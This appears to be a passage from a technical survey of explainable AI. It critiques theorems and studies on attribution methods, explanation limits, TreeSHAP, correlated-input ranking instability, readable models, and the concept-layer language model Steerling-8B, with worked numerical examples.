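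An unsuccessful search is also weaker evidence than a successful one. Finding a single acceptable input proves that acceptance is possible, but finding none shows that acceptance is unlikely only if the assumed limit on the slope is correct, and that limit is hard to establish for a deep network.

### One neighbourhood at a time

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) find a different limit in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* by treating explanations as surrogates. They show that eight methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, fit a linear formula to the network. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they use and in how they measure the error.

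They then prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear formula can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least d. For the example network, the formula x1 + 3x2 − 2 is exact near (2, 1), but at (0, 0) it gives −2 instead of the network's output of 0.

This result is milder than the one by Bilodeau and colleagues, who show that a complete and linear attribution may give no information about the neighbourhood someone asks about. Here, every explanation can still be accurate in its own neighbourhood.

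Han and colleagues also propose choosing a method that recovers the model's coefficients when the model is itself linear. For continuous inputs, plain gradients and SmoothGrad do this, while Integrated Gradients, gradient times input, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion return each coefficient multiplied by the input's value. But this criterion is appropriate only if the user wants sensitivities. The investor in the opening section, who wanted to know how much of the final sum came from each investment, needed the multiplied values instead.

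The criterion also shows that methods that only switch inputs on and off can miss an input's effect. For example, the model sin(πx) outputs 0 at both x = 1 and x = 0, so removing the input by setting it from 1 to 0 doesn't change the output, even though the output is 1 at x = 0.5.

Han and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. For 100 cases, they changed the inputs that each method rated least important, which should hardly affect the prediction if the ratings are right. When they replaced those inputs with zeros, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added random noise instead, plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best. The deletion tests in the previous section therefore favour methods that use the same kind of change as the test.

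### Advice that has to jump

An explanation should tell applicants who want a different decision in which direction to change their inputs, and it seems fair that nearly identical applicants should get nearly identical advice. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that no attribution method can guarantee both.

An attribution method is recourse sensitive if, whenever a person can get the result they want by making a change within their reach, the attributions point towards such a change. It is robust if the attributions vary continuously with the input. For any reasonable definition of the desired result, there is a continuous model for which no method has both properties.

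A model as simple as f(x) = x² can cause the conflict. Suppose a person wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can change x by at most 2.

1. Moving left is enough if (x − 2)² − x² ≥ 1, which means x ≤ 0.75.
2. Moving right is enough if x ≥ −0.75.
3. So the attribution must be negative below −0.75 and positive above 0.75. In between it may have either sign, but it can't be zero, because both directions work.
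4. A continuous function that goes from negative to positive has to pass through zero somewhere in between, which contradicts the previous step.

SmoothGrad is continuous, so it must fail for some input. Here it fails at x = 0, where its attribution, 2x, is zero even though the person could succeed by moving in either direction.

Fokkema and colleagues illustrate the problem with a system that rejects profile pictures when the person and the background are too similar in brightness. For one rejected picture, SHAP, LIME, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all produced flat maps that didn't show the user what to change, although darkening the background would have made the picture acceptable. The system's gradient is zero when the two average brightnesses are equal, even though making either one brighter or darker would increase the contrast.

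A counterfactual explanation, which gives the nearest input that would achieve the desired result, always points in a useful direction and therefore cannot be robust. For example, if the accepted inputs are all those outside a circle, the nearest one changes abruptly as a person's input crosses the centre.

Fokkema and colleagues think recourse should take priority, which seems right when the purpose is to help someone change a decision. They also suggest giving people a set of possible changes instead of one, so a person at x = 0 in the example above would learn that both directions work. The conflict also disappears for some simple models, such as a linear classifier, where the nearest accepted input is always unique.

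Correlated inputs create yet another conflict, between faithful, stable and complete rankings, according to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026).

### How long a complete explanation has to be

The results so far concern attributions and other local explanations. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, consider explanations of any kind, including text and computer code. They prove that if an AI performs well on a complex task, no explanation of it can be both completely faithful and understandable to people.

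They define a completely faithful explanation as one from which a fixed program can compute the probability of every possible output, to any desired precision. They assume that an explanation people can understand has to be short, since nobody can read and remember an unlimited amount of text, but they don't otherwise define what people can understand.

To measure the complexity of the task, they use the length of the shortest program that produces the correct output y when given the input x. This is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity, C(y|x). If Q(y|x) is the probability that the AI gives to the correct output, their inequality is roughly

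average of −log Q(y|x) + average length of the explanation ≥ average of C(y|x)

leaving out a constant and a term that grows only with the logarithm of the explanation's length.

The inequality holds because the explanation can be used to store the output y. A program can reconstruct the AI's probabilities from the explanation and then encode y in about −log Q(y|x) bits, since likelier outputs need shorter codes. The explanation and the code together can't take less space than the shortest program that produces y. If the correct output has a complexity of 10,000 bits and the AI's probabilities allow it to be encoded in 2,000, the explanation has to supply the other 8,000, which is about 1,000 characters of text.

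The result is more limited than the paper's title suggests. A program can always produce an output by printing it, so C(y|x) is never much larger than the length of the output. For a network that answers yes or no to a loan application, the right-hand side is at most a small constant, and the inequality sets no useful limit on the explanation. For a chatbot, the inequality can at most require an explanation about as long as the answer. The limit is likely to exceed what a person can read only when the output is very long or is something like an image. Nobody can compute C(y|x) in general, so we can't tell how close a real system comes to the limit.

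Suzuki and Wang conclude that the rules governing AI should assume that explanations will always be incomplete. This is sensible advice, but the theorem only partly supports it. They leave open how short an explanation could be if it only had to be approximately faithful, which is the question that matters for the methods in the earlier sections.

### From the model to the world

Scientists often explain a model to learn about what it predicts, such as a disease or the climate. Suppose one sensor's reading, x1, is the concentration of a chemical plus an error caused by room temperature, and a second sensor's reading, x2, is that error alone. The concentration and the temperature are unrelated. A network that computes x1 − x2 predicts the concentration perfectly, and its output falls by 1 for each unit of x2. An explanation that gives x2 a large negative sensitivity is right about the network,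 but a researcher who concludes from it that temperature affects the concentration is wrong.

Statisticians call an input like x2 a suppressor variable. It has no association with the target but improves the prediction by removing noise from another input. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists methods that give importance to suppressors, including gradients, relevance propagation, LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and permutation importance. For someone studying the network, this is correct, because the network does use the input.

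Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that better models and better explanations can't close this gap. Reliability tests compare a model's predictions with real outcomes, and faithfulness tests compare an explanation with the model. Neither checks whether the model reaches its predictions the way the world produces the outcomes. In the sensor example, the predictions and the explanation are already perfect, but the conclusion about temperature is still false. A detailed account of the network's hidden units would not help, because it would only add information about the network.

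Oh and Jin distinguish a strong and a weak use of such explanations. In the strong use, a scientist concludes that an input the model relies on is part of the actual mechanism. In the weak use, the scientist treats it as a possible mechanism worth investigating. They reject the strong use unless other evidence supports it, such as an established theory, similar systems whose workings are known, or an experiment on the phenomenon itself. In the sensor example, heating the room would settle the question, because x2 would change and the concentration would not. They think even the weak use needs some connection to outside knowledge, since otherwise a scientist can't tell a promising hypothesis from an accident of the training data.

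*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) is more optimistic, arguing that approximate explanations can justify scientific insights if researchers carefully define the explanations' limits and test their reliability. The two positions are compatible if researchers test the explanations against the phenomenon as well as the network. Testing against the network alone would not have revealed the mistake about temperature.

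The distinction matters because many people use explanations to learn about their data. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Of these, 59% wanted to understand patterns in data, one of the two most common goals along with increasing trust. 44% evaluated their explanations by comparing them with expert knowledge, which tests plausibility more than faithfulness. Another 24% either didn't evaluate faithfulness or assumed it. Even so, 76% found the explanations at least moderately helpful, though people with good experiences may have been more likely to respond.

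Research papers often leave the question undefined as well. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. In its classifications, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve, and 11% included a study with users. These figures are approximate, since the model's answers matched the researchers' on 88% of a sample of only 25.

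They recommend that every paper on explanations state who needs the explanation and for what purpose, and make a claim that an experiment could refute. They cite counterfactual explanations as a good example, because "the smallest change that would alter this prediction" is a definite target. The claim "this input is important" becomes definite only when someone specifies what should happen when the input changes.

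## Are other kinds of model easier to explain?

A linear model's output divides exactly among its inputs once someone has chosen a baseline. Decision trees and additive models also have exact descriptions that networks lack, but some questions about each kind of model remain hard to answer. Correlated inputs are a problem for all of them, because models that predict almost equally well can rank those inputs differently.

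### Regression

Unlike the attributions in earlier sections, a regression coefficient usually comes with a standard error, which estimates how much the coefficient would vary if researchers repeated the study with new data. Standard errors are especially useful when inputs are correlated. Suppose two inputs on a common scale have a correlation of ρ, and a linear regression uses n observations with a noise variance of σ². The difference between their coefficients then has a variance of about 2σ²/(n(1 − ρ)). At a correlation of 0.95, this variance is 20 times as large as for uncorrelated inputs, so the standard error is about 4.5 times as large. Readers can see from the large standard error that the data don't separate the two effects well.

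Logistic regression estimates the probability p of an event. Its linear formula describes the log-odds:

log(p/(1 − p)) = b + β1x1 + … + βnxn

The terms add up exactly to the log-odds. Raising x1 by 1 multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by exp(β1), the odds ratio. The effect on the probability itself is not constant. An odds ratio of 2 raises a probability of 50% to 67%, but a probability of 90% only to 95%. An input's effect on the probability, which is what most people care about, therefore depends on the other inputs, even in this simple model.

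Medical researchers who study how long patients survive often use the Cox model. It describes the hazard, the rate at which an event happens among people who have not yet had it:

h(t) = h0(t) · exp(β1x1 + … + βnxn)

The baseline hazard h0(t) can change over time in any way, but the hazard ratio, exp(β1), must stay constant. Kantidakis, Putter and colleagues (2020), in *Survival prediction models since liver transplantation*, fitted such a model to 62,294 US patients, using 97 facts about donors and recipients to predict death or failure of the transplanted liver. A previous transplant had a hazard ratio of 1.60, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.49 to 1.72. Donor age had a hazard ratio of 1.01 per year, so a donor 30 years older multiplies the hazard by 1.01^30, or about 1.35.

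These ratios describe the fitted model exactly, but the model wrongly assumed that every input's effect stays constant over time. The effects of 17 of the 97 inputs changed. Five of those 17, including a previous transplant, were among the 12 strongest inputs. The ratio of 1.60 for a previous transplant is therefore an average over the years, and a patient can't tell from it whether most of the extra risk comes early or late.

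The ratios also depend on how researchers fit the model. For livers donated after circulatory death rather than brain death, the hazard ratio was 1.48 in the model with all inputs, 1.44 after weak inputs were dropped, and 1.30 with a lasso penalty, which shrinks coefficients towards zero.

### Additive models

An additive model replaces each straight line of a linear model with a curve:

f(x) = b + f1(x1) + … + fn(xn)

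Explainable boosting machines are a modern version that learns the curves from many small decision trees. Each tree uses one input and corrects some of the remaining error. Adding up all the trees for one input gives its curve. A reader can see the whole model by plotting every curve.

The plots also avoid the limitation that the previous section's theorem places on complete attributions, because readers can see the slope directly on the curve.

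Curves for single inputs can't represent interactions. At the four points (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1), the example network outputs 0, 0, 0 and 3. The closest additive model gives −0.75, 0.75, 0.75 and 2.25, so it is off by 0.75 at every point. Explainable boosting machines can add terms for pairs of inputs, which a reader can plot as a coloured grid. One such term makes the fit exact, but there is no longer a unique way to divide the output of 3 at (2, 1) between the two inputs.

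| Part of the output at (2, 1) | Effects measured from the average | Effects measured from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.75 | 0 |
| x1 alone | 0.75 | 0 |
| x2 alone | 0.75 | 0 |
| x1 and x2 together | 0.75 | 3 |

Both columns describe the same function, and each adds up to 3. So once a model has even one interaction between inputs, we must choose a reference point to explain it, as we do for networks.

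### Trees, forests and TreeSHAP

We can explain a single decision tree's output by following the path that led to it. Suppose a tree returns 3 if x1 is above 1 and x2 is above 0.5, and returns 0 otherwise. If it splits on x1 first, the path for the input (0, 0) ends after that split, and the explanation is that x1 was too low. For an equivalent tree that splits on x2 first, the explanation is that x2 was too low. Both explanations are true, since either fact is enough for an output of 0, but a reader who sees only one may think the other input was irrelevant.

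Random forests and boosted trees add up or average the outputs of many trees, so their paths are too numerous to read. TreeSHAP, an algorithm from 2020, computes exact Shapley values for them without going through every subset of the inputs. It relies on two facts:

1. The Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values, so the algorithm can explain each tree separately.
2. Within a tree, whether a case reaches a particular leaf depends only on the inputs along the path to that leaf.

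A model with 100 trees, each six splits deep, has at most 64 leaves per tree. Each leaf depends on at most six inputs, which have 64 subsets. A simple method therefore needs only about 410,000 steps (100 × 64 × 64), however many inputs the model has, and TreeSHAP is more efficient.

TreeSHAP's values are "exact" only for a particular definition of a missing input, and its two common versions use different definitions. One uses marginal removal. The other, called path-dependent, follows both branches wherever a split uses a missing input, and weights each branch by the share of training rows that took it. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) reports that the path-dependent version is the most widely used because it is efficient, although it can explain equivalent trees differently.

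For example, suppose the output is 1 if x1 and x2 are both 1, and 0 otherwise. Of the ten training rows, four are (1, 1), four are (0, 0), one is (1, 0) and one is (0, 1). We want to explain the output at (1, 1).

| Method | Share of x1 | Share of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree splits on x1 first | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Path-dependent, tree splits on x2 first | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Marginal removal, either tree | 0.30 | 0.30 |

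In the tree that splits on x1 first, removing x2 leaves the case in the branch where x1 is 1. Four of the five rows there have an output of 1, so the average is 0.8. Removing x1 instead sends half the case to the branch where the output is always 0, so the average is 0.5. The order of the splits, which has no effect on the output, makes one input seem three times as important as the other. DeepLIFT has the same fault when applied to networks.

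### A network, a forest and a Cox model side by side

Kantidakis and colleagues also trained a random survival forest (a random forest adapted to survival times) and neural networks with one and two hidden layers. They ranked the Cox model's inputs by coefficient divided by standard error, the networks' inputs by Garson's algorithm, and the forest's inputs by permutation importance. The table gives the ranks of five inputs, with the underlying figures in brackets.

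| Input | Cox model (hazard ratio) | Network with one hidden layer (Garson score) | Forest (permutation importance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous transplant | 1 (1.60) | 1 (3.5%) | 2 (0.009) |
| Donor age | 2 (1.01 per year) | 8 (2.0%) | 1 (0.010) |
| Donation after circulatory death | 3 (1.48) | 4 (2.3%) | not in top 12 |
| Time in cold storage | 4 (1.26 per unit of its logarithm) | not in top 12 | 10 (0.002) |
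| Patient on life support | 7 (1.34) | 2 (2.5%) | 3 (0.007) |

A previous transplant is very important in all the models, but the importance of many other inputs differs between them, partly because it is measured differently. The Cox ranking reflects both the size and the certainty of an effect, so life support ranks below time in cold storage despite having a larger hazard ratio. Permutation importance reflects the effect on prediction error across all patients, so a rare condition can score low even if it is dangerous. Kantidakis and colleagues also note that forests tend to favour continuous inputs and those with many categories. The underlying liver disease, which has nine categories, ranked seventh in the forest.

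Only the Cox model's figures show whether an input raises or lowers the risk. This is a drawback of the two measures used for the networks and the forest, though Kantidakis and colleagues present it as a drawback of the models themselves. The network's derivatives, for example, would have had signs. Garson's algorithm also ignores the biases, so the low rank of donor age may not describe the network at all. When they retrained the two-hidden-layer network, its importance scores changed considerably, but the smaller network's scores were stable.

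The networks predicted only slightly better than the other models. On a scale where 0 is perfect and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25, the average error over ten years was 0.180 for both networks, 0.182 for the forest and 0.183 for the Cox model. A hospital that chose the Cox model would therefore lose little accuracy and gain hazard ratios with confidence intervals.

Researchers can compute confidence intervals for networks too, by retraining them many times. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* compares a network with partial least squares, a linear method that first combines correlated inputs into a few summary variables. Both models classified biological samples by the concentrations of small molecules. The procedure refits each model about 100 times, each time on a dataset of the original size made by drawing rows at random,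 with repeats, from the original data. The spread of each coefficient or connection weight across these fits gives its interval. The two models identified similar sets of significant molecules. The intervals reflect variation in the data and the training, but they don't account for the faults of connection weights described earlier.

### Which questions can a computer answer quickly?

A person may find a model easy to read and still be unable to answer a particular question about it. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compare models by how much computation such questions take. They consider models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. For a refused loan, the questions would be:

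- What is the smallest number of inputs that would have to change for the model to accept the applicant?
- What is the smallest set of her inputs that guarantees a refusal, whatever the others are?
- Does a particular set of inputs guarantee a refusal?
- If some inputs are fixed, how many combinations of the others lead to acceptance?

In the table, "fast" means the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means that, under standard assumptions, no method is fast in every case. The tree column covers a slightly wider class of diagrams that includes decision trees.

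| Question | Trees | Linear classifiers | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | fast | fast | hard |
| Smallest set that guarantees the decision | hard | fast | harder still |
| Whether a given set guarantees it | fast | fast | hard |
| Number of accepted combinations | fast | hard | hard |

The smallest change is easy to find in a linear classifier because each input affects the total separately. If an applicant needs 4 more points and three possible changes would add 3, 2 and 1 points, taking the largest first shows that two changes are enough. Counting the accepted combinations is easy in a decision tree because each leaf covers a known number of combinations. With ten yes/no inputs, a leaf that depends on three of them covers 2^7 = 128. The accepted combinations of a linear classifier aren't grouped this way, so they are harder to count.

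Networks are never easier to explain than trees or linear classifiers, and a finer analysis suggests that deep networks are harder than shallow ones. Neither trees nor linear classifiers are easier than the other on every question. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that computing time is the right definition of interpretability, and a linear formula with 10,000 terms is fast to analyse but unreadable. The results also concern the worst cases. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) point out that modern software routinely solves large instances of problems that are hard in theory, and that one important type of solver has become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s.

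Shapley values follow a similar pattern. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* that exact values are fast to compute for linear regressions, single trees and tree ensembles that output a number, as long as missing inputs take baseline values or values from marginal removal. With conditional removal, exact values are hard to compute even for these models when the averages come from an actual dataset. For networks, they are hard to compute even with a single fixed baseline.

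Tree ensembles that output a class by majority vote are also hard to explain. The vote applies a threshold after adding up the trees, so the user can no longer explain each tree separately. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) gives a method for such ensembles whose time grows as m^k, where k is the number of trees and m is the largest number of leaves in a tree. With 64 leaves, three trees take about 260,000 steps and ten take about 10^18. The user can avoid this problem by explaining the trees' average score instead of the final class.

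Some neural networks can be explained exactly, as can some other kinds of model. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists exact methods for several classes of model with a helpful structure, including graph neural networks, which process data about connected objects.

### Correlated inputs and unstable rankings

Exact Shapley values can still change when someone retrains the model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads prove that a ranking of correlated inputs cannot have all three of these properties:

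- It is faithful, meaning that it follows the importance scores of the model it explains.
- It is stable, meaning that it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is complete, meaning that it puts every pair of inputs in order, without ties. (Elsewhere, completeness means that attributions add up.)

The proof takes a few lines, and a computer has checked it. Suppose training can produce one model in which income has a higher score than debt, and another in which debt has the higher score. A complete ranking has to place either income or debt above the other. A stable ranking has to use the same order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them.

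The argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that training can produce both models. This holds when two inputs are interchangeable in the data and training involves some randomness, but it may not hold when one input clearly matters more. In a set of 32,581 consumer loans, the applicant's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important, and retraining never reversed that order.

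Caraker and colleagues also derive how unequal the scores of two equally useful inputs should be in one trained model.

| Model | Predicted ratio of the two scores | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 1/(1 − ρ²) | The input that the first tree uses leaves less for the other to explain |
| Lasso | infinite | It keeps one input and drops the other |
| Random forest | close to 1 with many trees | Each tree starts afresh |
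| Neural network | no general formula | The result depends on the starting weights |

The formula for boosted trees overestimates the effect. At a correlation ρ of 0.9, it predicts a ratio of 5.3, but in simulations the ratio was about 2.0 for trees with one split and 1.3 for trees three splits deep. Caraker and colleagues correct the formula for one-split trees to 1/(1 − 0.64ρ²), because a single split captures only about 64% of an input's variation. As ρ approaches 1, the corrected ratio levels off at about 2.8, while the original grows without limit.

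The paper's claim that the lasso drops one of two correlated inputs at every correlation is too strong. Suppose two inputs have true coefficients of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and the penalty is 0.3. With plenty of data, the lasso gives both a coefficient of 1 − 0.3/1.5 = 0.8, so their ratio is 1. The lasso does tend to drop one of two inputs when they are nearly identical and data are limited. Caraker and colleagues didn't test their predictions for the lasso or for random forests.

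They tested networks on breast tumour data with 30 inputs, and therefore 435 pairs of inputs. They called a pair unstable if the less common order of its two inputs appeared in more than 10% of the trained models. By this standard, 87% of the pairs were unstable for networks and 37% for boosted trees. Random sampling in KernelSHAP explains only a little of the result for networks, since repeating the sampling on one fixed network made 11% of the pairs unstable. But the test data also varied between the runs with boosted trees, and with fixed test data their figure fell to 23%.

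### How common is the problem, and what does averaging cost?

To find out how often rankings change, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 of the datasets (68%), the ranking of at least one pair of inputs with a correlation above 0.5 was unstable. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% for those with 20 or more.

A dataset counts toward the 68% if it has even one unstable pair, including a pair whose inputs both hardly matter, and larger datasets have many more pairs. The figure therefore doesn't mean that the most important input changes in 68% of datasets, as the paper's introduction suggests. Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound because a test with 20 models can miss an unstable pair, but such a test can also produce a false alarm. If the less common order truly occurs 5% of the time, the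 pair has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold by luck. With 30 such pairs, all independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 90%.

Their remedy, DASH, trains many models and averages each input's absolute SHAP values. If the average difference between two inputs' values is too small to distinguish from chance, the user reports a tie. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models reduced the rate of reversals between correlated inputs from 19% to 4%.

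The number of models needed grows quickly as two inputs become more alike. If their scores differ by Δ on average, and the difference varies between models with a standard deviation of σ, keeping reversals below 5% takes about 2.7σ²/Δ² models. For the tumours' perimeter and area, this is about 120 models. With 25 models, their order still reversed 30% of the time. The paper reports no reversals with 50, but only 50 models were available, so this result probably comes from comparing a single average with itself.

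Averaging also changes the subject of the explanation from a single model to what a training procedure tends to produce. This is useful to a scientist looking for robust patterns, but someone refused a loan wants to know about the model used in her case, and the average may describe that model badly.

This distinction matters in US credit law because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau questioned whether lenders could validate approximate explanations of complex models. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income and trained 25 boosted-tree models. For 43% of the refused applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on the model. More accurate explanations of each model would not remove this variation, because the models differ.

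### Should readable models replace explanations?

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use readable models instead. An explanation that matched a model perfectly would be as complicated as the model, so a simpler one has to be wrong somewhere, and readers usually can't tell where. She also argued that opaque models are often no more accurate when the inputs are meaningful quantities in a table, such as age or number of previous offences.

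Part of the case rests on the Rashomon effect, Leo Breiman's term for the existence of many different models that predict about equally well. Vidal and Ferry argue that developers can therefore choose a readable model from among the accurate ones. They quote Rudin and colleagues' remark that "understandable models have understandable flaws." Finding the best model with only a few inputs is hard in theory, but they describe recent software that selects inputs for linear regressions from as many as 100,000 candidates.

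The liver-transplant results support Rudin's view of accuracy, since the Cox model did almost as well as the networks. The insurance data described earlier support it less, since a network predicted costs clearly better than a linear regression did. An additive model is also readable and might have closed some of that gap, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy readable models lose in general. Developers can find out how much they would lose on their own task by training both kinds of model and comparing their accuracy.

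One objection is that the Rashomon effect also weakens what people can learn from a readable model. If many accurate models exist, the one a developer picked is only one account of the data, and an equally good model might use different inputs. This is a serious problem for a scientist looking for the causes of a disease, but it matters much less to a loan applicant, who needs to know how the lender's model works and can see that directly if the model is readable.

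Readability also doesn't guarantee that people will find a model's mistakes, as the experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed. Some people who need an explanation can't choose the model. An outside auditor may have to examine a system that a company already uses. And a short formula over raw pixels or words is unlikely to work well, because a single pixel means little without its neighbours.

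### Language models designed to be interpretable

For language, a possible compromise is to keep a large network but make its last steps readable. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs. They try to train the model so that its explanations are faithful. In their view, this means that the model should use the variables in an explanation to compute its prediction, so that changing a variable changes the output accordingly, and that each variable's label should match what the variable represents.

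Steerling-8B has a layer of concepts between the transformer and the final scores. In simplified form, the layer writes the hidden state h as a sum:

h = c1e1 + c2e2 + … + r

Each c is the activation of one concept, each e is that concept's direction, and r is whatever the named concepts leave out. The score of a possible token is the product of h with that token's weights w, so it divides in the same way:

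score = c1(e1·w) + c2(e2·w) + … + r·w

If a concept has an activation of 2 and e·w is 1.5, it adds exactly 3 to the score. Setting its activation to zero removes that amount at this step. To teach the model its concepts, Madsen and colleagues built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used software to label over a trillion tokens of text with them.

The model also learns by filling in masked tokens, so masking a token to test its importance should not produce an off-distribution input.

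However, the exact division covers only the last step. The concept layer contains 4% of the model's parameters, and an ordinary transformer computes the activations that enter it. A user can see that a concept raised a word's score, but finding out why the prompt activated the concept still requires an attribution through the rest of the network. Any part of the score that comes from r also remains unexplained, and a concept's label can be wrong.

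To measure how much the concept layer reduces performance, Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without it over a thousandfold range of computing power. They report a small loss that did not change with scale. Larger models also predicted concepts more accurately and based more of each prediction on them. Training rewards the models for both, so these improvements are weaker evidence of faithfulness than an independent test would be.

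Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This gap doesn't measure the effect of interpretability alone on performance, because the other models had more training and most likely different data. The comparison with and without the concept layer is more informative, although it leaves out the work of building the library and labelling the text.
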